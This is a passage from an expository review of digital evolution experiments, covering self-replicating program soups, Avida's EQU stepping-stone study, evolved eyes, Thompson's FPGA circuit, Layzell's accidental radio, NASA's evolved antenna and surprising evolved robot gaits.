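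This calculation is only a rough guide because it combines two dialects of BFF. The soup size comes from the 2024 experiments, while the figure of 29 million comes from a newer dialect with a single copy instruction that also moves the read head. In the newer dialect, interactions produced a replicator after five million tapes, which would be just 38 epochs of a soup this size, yet 60 per cent of the 2024 soups had no takeover in 16,000 epochs. Some of the gap could come from the difference in dialect and some from replicators that died before spreading.

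Replicators still need interaction to take over. Random search treats each tape separately, so a replicator it finds never overwrites anything. Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators have to be assembled from smaller pieces. They cancelled any interaction that joined copied pieces of code beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, and a limit as low as two slowed their appearance only somewhat, but they no longer took over. Even when all copying was forbidden and programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, 40 per cent of runs produced a replicator within 50 million epochs. The detector could identify these replicators because it tests copying outside the soup.

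If any tape can interact with any other, the number of replicators can roughly double at each step, so one can become 131,072 in about 17 steps. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also arranged 32,400 tapes on a grid where programs could interact only with others at most two places away. Replicators then spread across the grid as a wave, in a time proportional to its side length, and different kinds could coexist and compete for space.

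### How common replicators are

In the Avida system, programs written in a language of 26 instructions evolve by copying themselves. C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, tested all of the roughly 209 billion possible Avida programs that are eight instructions long and found that 914 could replicate, or one in 228 million. No program of seven instructions could. All 914 contain the three instructions that allocate memory for an offspring, copy an instruction and divide.

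Longer programs do not have to be rarer. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, had drawn random Avida programs of several lengths and found these numbers of replicators per billion:

- 6 at length 8
- 58 at length 15
- 106 at length 30
- about 57 at length 100, based on 17 in a sample of 300 million

The search for a 15-instruction replicator succeeded because most of the instructions could be almost anything. If every instruction had to be right, 1,000 processors each testing a million programs per second would need about 50,000 years to find it. Adami and LaBar relate the share of sequences that work, P, to the information a working sequence needs, I, with the formula P = D^(−I), where D is the number of possible symbols and I is measured in units of one symbol. With D = 26 and P = 58 in a billion, I is 5.1, so a 15-instruction replicator needs only about five instructions'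 worth of information.

In the same paper, Adami and LaBar also tested the effect of symbol frequencies, which were later tuned in BFF. They searched random seven-letter strings for the word "origins". With all letters equally likely, a billion strings have about a one in eight chance of containing the word, and their search did not find it. When they drew letters at the frequencies of English text, it appeared twice in a billion strings. This method, which they call a biased typewriter, needs no copying or selection, only symbols drawn in proportions closer to those in working sequences.

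The counterexample in the 2024 paper is SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a given address if the result is zero or less. SUBLEQ can in principle perform any computation, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote a replicator in it by hand. Soups of random SUBLEQ programs remained almost uniformly random after billions of executions. But when the researchers planted a replicator, its copies often took over quickly, so the obstacle was getting a first replicator to appear.

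No replicators appeared in SUBLEQ, and the researchers suspect that this is because SUBLEQ replicators are too long. The shortest they could write takes 60 bytes, and one in a modified version of the language takes 25, still much longer than the first replicators in the other languages. The Avida results suggest that length alone is a poor guide to how likely replicators are to appear, because a long program can have many working variants. Counting the replicators in random SUBLEQ code would better test why none appeared.

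Other languages make self-replication almost trivial. In a version of Forth, a language that keeps its working values on a stack, one byte is a complete replicator because it can copy itself to the first position on the partner's tape. Replicators took over almost all soups in this language within 1,000 epochs. In an older system by Walter Fontana, functions took other functions as input, and the population often converged on the identity function, which returns whatever it receives and so produces a copy of itself when applied to itself. How easily replicators arise thus depends heavily on the instructions the designer provides.

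A system that can perform any computation does not necessarily support self-replication. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, constructed a cellular automaton that can run any computer program but cannot support self-replication beyond trivial cases. Heads that move between its cells do the computing. A head stops permanently if it meets another head or enters a cell that another head has marked. Each head can compute in its own territory, but no information passes between heads, which rules out nontrivial self-replication. SUBLEQ, by contrast, has replicators that work once somebody supplies them.

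Replicators do not have equal chances when they compete. C G and colleagues put ten copies of each of the 914 Avida replicators into one population and let it evolve, repeating the experiment 200 times. Descendants of just three programs won 131 of the 200 contests. These three had the highest fitness at the start, so measuring the fitness of all 914 beforehand would have identified the likely winners. The identity of the first replicator matters more if replicators are so rare that it meets no rivals. The 914 fall into two types with different copying mechanisms, and single mutations do not connect the two types. When each replicator evolved alone, only programs of one type went on to perform new logical operations.

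### Copying and calculating on the same tape

The 2024 group also got replicators in the machine code of the Z80, a commercial 8-bit processor not designed for evolution experiments. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with random 32-byte Z80 programs and added a task. They divided 524,288 programs among 32 grids, called niches, and assigned each niche a polynomial such as n² + n.

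Before a program could interact with a partner, the computer tested whether it correctly evaluated a polynomial on three inputs. A program that failed interacted with probability 0.3, and one that passed interacted with probability 1 minus a penalty for slow execution. Passing only gave a program more opportunities to run its own copying code. Programs that could both replicate and evaluate their polynomial evolved consistently within a million epochs.

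The first replicators to dominate were chains of repeated instruction pairs, each pair writing two bytes onto the partner's tape. These chains filled all 32 bytes and left no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Replicators built around LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a block of memory, then replaced them. An LDIR replicator needs only four bytes, and the number of solved tasks rose as programs used the remaining space.

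LDIR replicators also took over when Cicala and colleagues removed the tasks, probably because a random mutation is less likely to hit one of their vital bytes. But the takeover was slower without tasks, even though all programs then interacted at the full rate. When the group disabled LDIR and its closest relatives, a more complicated copying loop evolved. It took over consistently only when there were tasks to solve. Without them, the change was still incomplete after ten million epochs. Random search can explain how a first replicator appears, but not how one copying method replaces another, which requires inheritance and selection.

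As a side effect of the penalty for slow code, many programs evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, some programs halted early during the test but kept running during an interaction, when they needed the time to copy themselves. This was possible because one processor register held the task's input during the test, which was nonzero in 15 of 16 cases, but always held zero during an interaction.

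Harder polynomials also required some exchange between the niches. In the standard set-up, a program had a 5 per cent chance of getting a partner from anywhere in the population. When the niches were completely separate, programs solved only linear tasks, and a 50 per cent chance gave worse results than 5 per cent. Devoting the entire population to a single task did not help, nor did giving partial credit for nearly correct answers. Programs that could already solve an easier task apparently provided useful starting points for harder ones.

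When Cicala and colleagues had the computer copy programs directly, the population solved more of the harder polynomials, because programs had all 32 bytes for arithmetic and their offspring were exact copies. Populations that had to evolve their own copying solved fewer tasks, but in more varied ways.

### Tapes with a limited supply of energy

Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, made every instruction use one unit of energy. Their population had 16,384 random Z80 tapes, again of 32 bytes, and each tape received 24 units per epoch. Both programs in a pair ran at the same time, and the one with more energy ran faster. They also added an instruction, STEAL, which let a program take energy from its partner but keep only 80 per cent of it.

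Suppose that both partners make a copy in 11 steps and that STEAL takes 10 units of energy, ignoring the cost of the instruction. If neither steals, each gains 13 units. If only one steals, it gains 21 and its partner gains 3. If both steal, each gains 11. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a program gains more by stealing whatever its partner does, but both gain less when both steal than when neither does.

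Jha and colleagues call replication without STEAL "cooperation". The term means only that the programs do not waste shared energy, since they still overwrite each other. Self-replicators evolved from the random tapes and made little use of STEAL, even with random partners and no memory of earlier encounters. In standard models of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rarely lasts under these conditions.

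Part of the reason is that a program that steals too much can leave the pair with too little energy to finish a copy. Programs that save energy also run faster in later encounters and can overwrite a thief before it finishes. Thieves still made up about a fifth of the population on average in tests with a one-byte version of STEAL, with little difference between efficiencies of 25 and 95 per cent. Their share varied more with the amount taken, ranging from 7.5 to 31 per cent, but it did not consistently rise or fall as that amount increased.

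In a simplified model by the same group, thieves take over if the energy left after an encounter determines which program replicates, because they can use what they have just stolen, while cooperators take over if the energy from before the encounter determines it. When this timing rule could also evolve, cooperators won wherever mutual stealing reduced the total energy or left it unchanged, and kept a substantial share even where it increased the total.

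Cooperation with random partners also depended on an even energy supply. When some places received much more energy than others, populations with random partners declined to simple programs with little energy. Populations whose programs met only their neighbours did better. Efficient replicators evolved first in the rich areas and later spread into the poor ones.

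## How do small mutations build a complex function?

Cicala and colleagues suspected that easy tasks gave their Z80 programs useful starting points for harder ones. Such a starting point is called a stepping stone, an intermediate form that small changes can turn into a more complex one. The best-known experiment on stepping stones dates from 2003 and used Avida, the system with 26 instructions. Because Avida can save a program's complete ancestry, the experiment also bears on whether small edits can add up to something complex, which Ewert, Dembski and Marks questioned about Tierra.

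### Avida's design

Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993 at the California Institute of Technology, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. In the magazine feature *Digital Evolution*, Adami says Tierra proved that computer programs can evolve. He wanted a system he could experiment on the way the biologist Richard Lenski experiments on bacteria.

Unlike Tierra, Avida gives every program its own memory and a place on a grid. A program copies itself much as in Tierra, but its offspring replaces the oldest program in the immediate neighbourhood (Adami and Brown, 1994, *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*). An improved program therefore spreads gradually from neighbour to neighbour, whereas in Tierra it could displace programs anywhere in memory. Adami and Brown compared how long genomes lasted in the two systems and found relatively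 more old ones in Avida. They concluded that Avida's populations stay more varied and are less likely to get stuck with one mediocre program.

Avida also rewards programs for completing tasks on the experimenter's list. Programs can read numbers from their environment and write numbers back. A program that outputs the correct answer to a task gets extra processor time, so it copies itself sooner. The list acts as a fitness function, although the programs still have to copy themselves.

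### Nine functions and their rewards

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) rewarded programs for performing logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, does any logic. It compares two strings position by position and gives 0 where both have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. To perform any other function, a program must combine nand instructions with others that read the inputs, move them and write the result.

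The hardest function on the list was EQU, short for "equals", which gives 1 wherever the two inputs match. It takes at least five nand operations, which can be arranged in more than one way. Here are two arrangements, for the inputs X = 0011 and Y = 0101.

| Step | One route | Another route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X nand Y = 1110 | X nand X = 1100 (NOT X) |
| 2 | X nand 1110 = 1101 | Y nand Y = 1010 (NOT Y) |
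| 3 | Y nand 1110 = 1011 | 1100 nand 1010 = 0111 (OR) |
| 4 | 1101 nand 1011 = 0110 (XOR) | X nand Y = 1110 (NAND) |
| 5 | 0110 nand 0110 = 1001 (EQU) | 0111 nand 1110 = 1001 (EQU) |

Both routes pass through simpler functions that Lenski and colleagues also rewarded. For example, a program that performs XOR is one nand operation away from EQU, provided it has the instructions to handle the numbers. The next table lists all nine rewards. Its last column gives the length of the shortest known program that a person has written for each function, from a list on the blog The Austringer.

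| Function | Gives 1 where | Fewest nand operations | Speed multiplied by | Shortest hand-written program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| AND | both are 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| OR_N | one is 1 or the other is 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| OR | at least one is 1 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| AND_N | one is 1 and the other is 0 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| NOR | both are 0 | 4 | 16 | 19 |
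| XOR | they differ | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| EQU | they match | 5 | 32 | 19 |

A program earned each reward only once, and only if all 32 digits were right. The rewards multiplied, so a program that performed all nine functions ran 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as fast as a program of the same length that performed none. Processor time also rose in proportion to a program's length, as in some Tierra runs.

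Each population began as 3,600 copies of a hand-written program of 50 instructions. Fifteen instructions copied the program, and the other 35 were identical instructions that did nothing. Each new copy had 0.225 mutations on average, including replacements, insertions and deletions of single instructions. Occasionally, a faulty division duplicated or deleted a longer stretch. A run lasted about 16,000 generations, calculated at the ancestor's copying speed. No single mutation could give the ancestor even the simplest of the nine functions.

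### Runs with and without the simpler rewards

Lenski and colleagues ran the experiment under three kinds of reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once in every case, so no single function or pair was indispensable. The drop from 46 to 34 per cent could easily be chance, but the probability of a difference as large as 23 populations versus none arising by chance is below 4.3 in a billion.

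Lenski and colleagues had expected EQU to evolve much less often when it was the only function rewarded, but it evolved in none of the 50 populations run this way. Too few attempts can't explain the result, because these populations had shorter genomes and faster generations and so tested more genomes on average than populations also rewarded for other functions (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million). EQU could still evolve this way on rare occasions. If 6 per cent of such populations eventually succeeded, a set of 50 would contain no success about one time in twenty.

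### Why keeping partial successes matters

Suppose a function needs five changes, each of which occurs on average once in 1,000 trials. If nothing preserves an incomplete set, all five must occur in the same trial, which takes about 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, trials. If selection keeps each change as soon as it occurs, and the changes must come in a fixed order, the average wait is 1,000 trials per change, or about 5,000 in total. If they can come in any order, the total is about 2,300.

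If two of the five changes are useless unless they occur together, that pair takes about a million trials, and the other three add just 3,000. The total depends almost entirely on the largest group of changes that must occur together before selection can favor them.

The mutation rates in Avida lead to a similar result. A particular instruction changes into another particular one about once in 10,000 copies, and a run contains roughly 57 million births. If the whole population were one mutation away from a new function, that mutation would occur thousands of times. Two particular mutations would occur in the same copy about once every two runs, and three about once in 17,500 runs. The real odds of getting the function are better, because many different mutations may produce it and because a program with one of the required mutations can survive and pass it to a descendant that gets the next.

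### One lineage, mutation by mutation

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population. Its most common program at the end of the run was 344 steps from the ancestor, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. The program was 83 instructions long and performed all nine functions.

EQU first appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3 per cent, and these may have persisted because a beneficial mutation followed soon after. Two harmful steps cut fitness by more than half. One of these two made copying much less efficient, and the next mutation repaired the damage.

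The other came at step 110 and destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND. Only two programs ever had the resulting genome, yet an offspring of one of them was the first to perform EQU. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the program that performed EQU. The program could no longer perform EQU, so the mutation was necessary in that genome. The step that produced EQU also destroyed the program's ability to perform AND, but by the reward table, the two changes together still made it about eight times as fast.

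To find which instructions EQU depended on, the researchers replaced each of the program's 60 instructions in turn with one that does nothing. Thirty-five of the replacements destroyed EQU. Of those 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. Eight of the 35 came from the ancestor, and the other 27 had evolved. All but one of those 27 were in place before any program in the lineage performed EQU. A single mutation produced EQU, but only because selection for other functions had already assembled most of the instructions that EQU required.

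The other 22 successful populations took different routes. EQU first appeared between 51 and 721 steps after the ancestor, although 16 suitable mutations would have been enough. The last change before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 populations, and in three of those cases EQU depended on it. The programs that first performed EQU were between 49 and 356 instructions long, and between 17 and 43 of their instructions were individually necessary. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write by hand used 19 instructions. The program with only 17 necessary instructions did not perform EQU with fewer than 19, because it also had redundant parts. Removing one instruction at a time does not show that a part is needed if another part can replace it.

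### Whether the reward table supplied the answer

Ewert, Dembski and Marks argued in a 2009 conference paper that the rewards for simpler functions gave the search information about its target. The paper's abstract, which Marks's website reprints in *Winston Ewert, William Dembski, and Robert Marks Publish Mainstream Scientific Paper* (2009), calls this "stair step active information". They start from a theorem that no search method beats blind search when performance is averaged over all possible problems. In most of those problems, one candidate's score doesn't help predict the scores of similar ones, so a method can do better only if it suits the structure of the problem at hand. In Avida, people provided that structure by rewarding functions that need few nand operations on the way to EQU, which needs five. Ewert, Dembski and Marks also report that a simple evolutionary strategy with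 the same information finds EQU using far fewer instructions.

An earlier Avida experiment supports part of this argument. Adami wanted programs to add two numbers. In a passage from his book that Science and Culture Today quotes, he recalls that rewarding calculations alone was not enough, because the code needed to earn the reward was too rare to appear by random mutation. He then rewarded programs for reading and writing numbers, which they soon did without adding them. Addition evolved only after he also rewarded programs for writing out a number they had just read. Adami and Brown give the resulting scale for an average time slice of 30 units:

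- 7 units for each read or write instruction
- 30 units for repeating the last number read
- 100 units for writing the sum of two numbers read earlier

Each kind of reward was available up to three times. With suitable mutation rates and a population of 1,600, the population in every run learned to add before the run's scheduled end. Adami therefore found a workable set of steps partly by trial and error. Science and Culture Today concludes that he guided the process "step by step to the answer" and that such a process is no longer evolution.

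The rewards specify what a program must do but don't contain the code for doing it. In *hw6 The evolutionary origin of complex features*, a course exercise that repeats the EQU experiment, the settings file lists each task, the size of its reward and how many times a program can earn it. The evaluator checks only the program's output, not the instructions that produced it. The Panda's Thumb's *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014), a combative blog post against intelligent design, points out that the 23 successful populations performed EQU in 23 different ways, none of which matched the hand-written program. Adami and Brown had made a similar point about addition in 1994. Their rewards created a gradient that led to the task by many routes, although they accepted that such a short list of rewards limits the kinds of solution that can evolve.

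In another Avida experiment, programs evolved a way of counting their steps. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* calls this "a complete surprise" because the experiment did not require measuring distance. The rewards allowed a method that the experimenters had not thought of.

The 35 necessary instructions in the traced program seem to fit the biochemist Michael Behe's definition of irreducible complexity, in which a system stops working if any one of its parts is removed. In a 2014 review, Ewert disputed this, arguing that the parts must also be improbable. He calculated that three parts, each with a 1 in 368 chance, would come together by luck about once in 50 million programs. An Avida instruction has a 1 in 26 chance, so he considered it too simple to count as a part. But his threshold is for systems of only three parts, and EQU needed far more. The Panda's Thumb notes that the populations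 rewarded only for EQU had already tested whether luck was enough, and none evolved the function.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could be built from other useful ones. They answered that evolutionary theory requires this. Darwin proposed that complex features arise by modifying simpler ones that were already useful, so a fair test has to include useful simpler features. Lenski's group and its critics agree about the main result but disagree about what it means for living things. Even *Minivida*, a simplified web version of Avida from the critics' side, describes the rewarded functions as stepping stones.

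The experiment shows that mutation and selection can build a function that depends on dozens of instructions, without anyone specifying those instructions, if simpler functions are useful in their own right. Whether the simpler forms of a particular organ were useful to the animals that had them is a question for biology and can't be settled with Avida. The result also means that the choice of intermediate rewards can determine whether an evolutionary search succeeds often or never.

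A series of useful intermediate steps may not be enough to build a complex function if each step offers only a slight advantage. In the EQU experiment, even the smallest reward doubled a program's speed. In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Nelson and Sanford found that no new logic functions evolved in Avida when mutations changed fitness by about 7.5 per cent or less.

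### Different eyes for different tasks

Darwin used the eye as his example of a complex organ. Tiwary, Young and colleagues evolved eyes in simulated agents in *What if eye...?* (*Science Advances*, 2025). Each agent was a sphere that controlled its speed and direction, and its genome described its eyes. Every population began with mutated versions of an agent that had one eye with a single photoreceptor (light sensor).

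Each generation had 16 agents. Each agent received a new neural network, which learned to steer over up to a million steps of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. An agent's fitness was its average score over six test episodes. Offspring inherited the design of the eyes but none of the learned behaviour, so an eye design succeeded only if a new network could learn to use it.

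Tiwary and colleagues gave different populations different tasks. In Navigation, agents had to move quickly through a maze without hitting the walls. In Detection, they had to pick out one sphere, the "food", from others that differed only in the rotation of a fine pattern. The team ran each task five times, for 50 generations each time, using different random numbers.

- Most Navigation agents ended up with seven eyes spread around the body, each with a row of four photoreceptors. Together the eyes covered 135 degrees.
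- Detection agents typically had two eyes facing forward, each with a grid of 15 by 15 photoreceptors.

The Navigation agents first evolved many eyes with one photoreceptor each, like the compound eyes of most insects. From about generation 15, many of them changed to fewer eyes with more photoreceptors, which resemble the unusual eyes of Strepsiptera, a small order of insects. Tiwary and colleagues think that ordinary compound eyes were replaced because the simulation left out some of their probable advantages, such as the way nerve cells pool signals from neighbouring units. The unexpected design may therefore be mostly an artifact of the simulation.

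A second experiment kept the body of the Detection agents fixed and let only pupil size evolve. A smaller pupil gives a sharper image but also a noisier one, because halving the radius cuts the light to a quarter. The pupils shrank almost to pinholes, and performance stopped improving.

Tiwary and colleagues then repeated the experiment but let lenses evolve from generation 30 on. The first lenses had random shapes and made the agents worse at the task. By generation 50 the lenses were slightly convex, and later they focused light well enough for the pupils to widen again. By generation 130 the agents could reliably find the food, whereas agents without lenses found it only occasionally, by chance.

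The researchers didn't specify a convex lens, but their setup made one easy to evolve. The genome described the optics of an eye with 18 numbers: sixteen heights on a four-by-four grid for the lens, one number for how strongly its material bends light, and one for the pupil. Evolution could adjust each number slightly. Agents gained 10 points for reaching the food and lost 10 for touching the wrong sphere. They also gained points for progress towards the food, so a slightly better eye could raise the score before it was good enough to complete the task. Someone who knew optics could have predicted the convex lens from this genome and scoring.

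## What unexpected designs has evolution found in circuits, robots and software?

Some evolved solutions, unlike the convex lens, rely on things that the designers left out of their description of the system or thought they had ruled out. The best-known examples come from hardware, where anything physical that affects a circuit can affect its score.

### A chip that tells two tones apart

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that Thompson evolved on a real chip at the University of Sussex. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can change by writing bits to the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. Each cell could apply a logic function to signals from its four neighbours or pass a signal through unchanged. Eighteen bits configured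 each cell, so the genome had 1,800 bits. Thompson could load any genome and measure what it did, because no configuration could damage the chip.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or with components outside the chip, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves repeat. Many people thought 100 such cells could not do the task.

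To score a genome, the computer played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while a separate circuit added up the output voltage over each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the score was:

score = |k₁ × (mean total for 1 kHz) − k₂ × (mean total for 10 kHz)|

The constants k₁ and k₂ corrected for small measurement differences between the tones. Without them, circuits that just copied the input to the output earned a little credit, and evolution never produced anything better. Earlier attempts had also failed when the evaluator recorded the output only as a logical 0 or 1. Measuring the voltage itself gave credit for slight improvements.

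The population had 50 genomes. Each generation, the best one survived unchanged, and the others were replaced by offspring with 2.7 mutations on average. In the first generation, the best circuit produced 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 it mostly copied its input, and by generation 2,800 it separated the tones with only brief errors. The last errors disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped the run at 5,000. At five seconds per test, the run took two to three weeks.

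Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed, using a program that held cells constant one after another and kept each change that did not lower the score. With some manual checking, this left 32 cells. Some of them had no connection that could influence the output. Holding one of these constant badly disrupted the circuit, even though the output of its logic function was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

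Later tests partly explained how the circuit worked. The unconnected cells lay beside signal paths whose delays were critical. The circuit became inactive within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, yet soon after the input dropped, its output depended on how long the pulse had lasted. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution*, attribute the timing to a subtle analogue property, possibly stray capacitance (the unintended storage of charge between parts of a chip). Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

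The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree Celsius range that the population had experienced during evolution. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 degrees with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one tone became unsteady. He also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The best genome's score fell by about 7 per cent, but another genome came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

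Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab, but Thompson's measurements suggest it was less fragile than that. They also say that the perfect score was hoped for and that the surprise was how the circuit achieved it. Thompson partly foresaw even that, since he ran the experiment to let evolution freely use the physical behaviour of silicon, but he could not have predicted which cells or effects it would use.

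### An oscillator that was a radio

Bird and Layzell report experiments in which Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The target frequency was 25 kHz. Oscillators normally get their timing from a capacitor, and he supplied none. At first he rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, but random transistor circuits almost never oscillate, so evolution had nothing to build on. He then gave credit for any output, including noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was:

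score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and k is a constant. The readings covered two milliseconds in total.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency kept changing. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and the waves stayed stable long enough for the circuits to pass the evaluation. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open programmable switch provided the very high input resistance that a receiver needs. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Layzell describes his reaction as "a mixture of respect and humor".

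The radio circuits satisfied the scoring rule but did not do what Layzell wanted. The real oscillators did the task, but some also relied on their surroundings. Several stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They started again if Layzell reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but not if he set the switches in a different order. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground and stopped working without it.

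Bird and Layzell argue that the radio was only the second device to build a sensor that nobody had specified. The first was an electrochemical device that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Iron threads grew between electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate, and Pask supplied more current when the device behaved as he wanted. In about half a day, the device learned to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. Bird and Layzell think a simulation could not produce a new sensor this way, because its programmer must decide in advance which signals can affect which parts.

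### Why such designs are fragile

To design Thompson's circuit on paper, an engineer would need equations for how every piece of metal and silicon in it interacts. This is impractical, so engineers divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts can affect one another, and work with a simplified description of each part. For example, an FPGA cell is a group of transistors that can take intermediate voltages, but engineers follow rules that let them treat it as a switch with two states.

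Evolution on real hardware needs no such description. Selection depends only on measured behaviour, so it favours any property that mutations can bring into play to raise the score, even one missing from the designer's model. Even noise can help. *Evolution in Materio* describes work by Thompson and Christoph Wasshuber on single-electron transistors at a temperature too high for them to work normally. Evolution produced a NOR gate that used the resulting thermal noise.

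The evaluator tests a circuit only under the conditions of the run, so a circuit that relies on these properties scores as well as one that does not, provided the chip, the room and the nearby equipment stay the same. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, measured the consequences on modern chips. They evolved an oscillator on one chip and loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third oscillated at about 30 kHz, far from the intended frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 degrees raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, but the circuit recovered once the chip cooled.

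For comparison, Whitley and colleagues loaded a simple hand-made oscillator onto four chips. It ran on all four, at frequencies that differed by at most 6 per cent. The chips were therefore similar enough to run a design that used them in a simple way, but not one that had adapted to a single chip.

Thompson proposed testing each genome on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit would then score well only if it worked on all of them. This might make designs more robust, but the experimenter has to think of which conditions to vary, and few people would have thought to include the soldering iron.

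Research on this kind of circuit nearly stopped after the manufacturer, Xilinx, discontinued the chip. Later FPGAs had encrypted or undocumented configuration files, so researchers could no longer evolve the bits directly. Whitley and colleagues consider this the main reason for the decline, while others blame slow testing and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Most researchers now evolve circuits in simulation because manufacturers need designs that work on every copy of a device.

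### An antenna for three satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission used simulation to evolve an antenna for its three satellites. Each satellite was about half a metre across and carried two antennas. Each antenna had to weigh no more than 165 grams, fit in a cylinder 15 centimetres high and wide, and transmit well over a wide range of angles.

Linden, Hornby and colleagues used a small construction program as the genome for a wire antenna. Each instruction either added a piece of wire of a given length or rotated the direction of the next piece. A simulator computed the finished antenna's electrical behaviour. The score multiplied three penalties, one for power reflected back at the transmitter and two for weak signals at the required angles, so lower scores were better.

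The first design had four identical arms and met the requirements. While it was being tested for flight, NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, so the antenna also had to transmit upwards, along its own axis. The engineers knew that four symmetrical arms would send no signal in that direction, so they switched to a single arm. They also excluded branching wires, which had been hard to build precisely. Because the satellites spun, they replaced one of the penalties to favour equal signal strength all the way round. They had a new prototype within a month.

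The evolved antenna was a short wire bent at irregular angles. Reid compares it to a bent paperclip and says that no engineer would have drawn it. It took this shape because the score measured electrical behaviour and gave no credit for symmetry or simplicity. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, two evolutionary algorithms with different genomes and scores both produced antennas that met the requirements. The success therefore did not depend on one particular encoding.

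A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission. On a model of the spacecraft, two of the contractor's antennas achieved 38 per cent efficiency, one of each kind achieved 80 per cent, and two evolved antennas achieved 93 per cent. The evolved design took about three person-months, compared with five for the conventional one. These results compare evolution with only one contractor's design, and another engineer might have done better. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006, carrying what Linden and colleagues call the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

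The antenna still performed well when built because the simulator accurately modeled the physical effects that mattered. Measurements in a test chamber confirmed that it met the requirements. Evolution had found a shape that engineers might not have thought of, but they could check it with their usual methods because it worked by well-understood physics.

### Robots and programs that used what was left

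In several cases collected by Lehman and colleagues, the experimenters thought the task was impossible or had a known best solution.

In one Avida experiment, programs evolved to follow a trail of nutrients. They could sense whether they were on the trail and which way it turned, but not where it ended, so the experimenters expected the best program to take one step too many and incur a small penalty for leaving the trail. But one run produced a program that got a perfect score by counting a fixed number of steps and stopping exactly at the end. The same count would presumably fail on a longer trail.

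Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage. They grouped simulated gaits by how often each foot touched the ground and searched for the fastest gait in every group using MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each type. The team assumed that the group in which no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The researchers had measured only foot contact and overlooked the other parts of the leg.

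In another experiment, researchers used the MAP-Elites algorithm to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close on its own, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box. Instead, the arm struck the box at an angle that forced the fingers apart, and the gripper then held the box firmly.

An older simulated arm evolved a way of reaching its targets even though a bug, unknown to the experimenters, had disabled the main motor that turned the whole arm. The arm swung its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia turned the base. Because of the bug, this solution took five times as long as usual to evolve.

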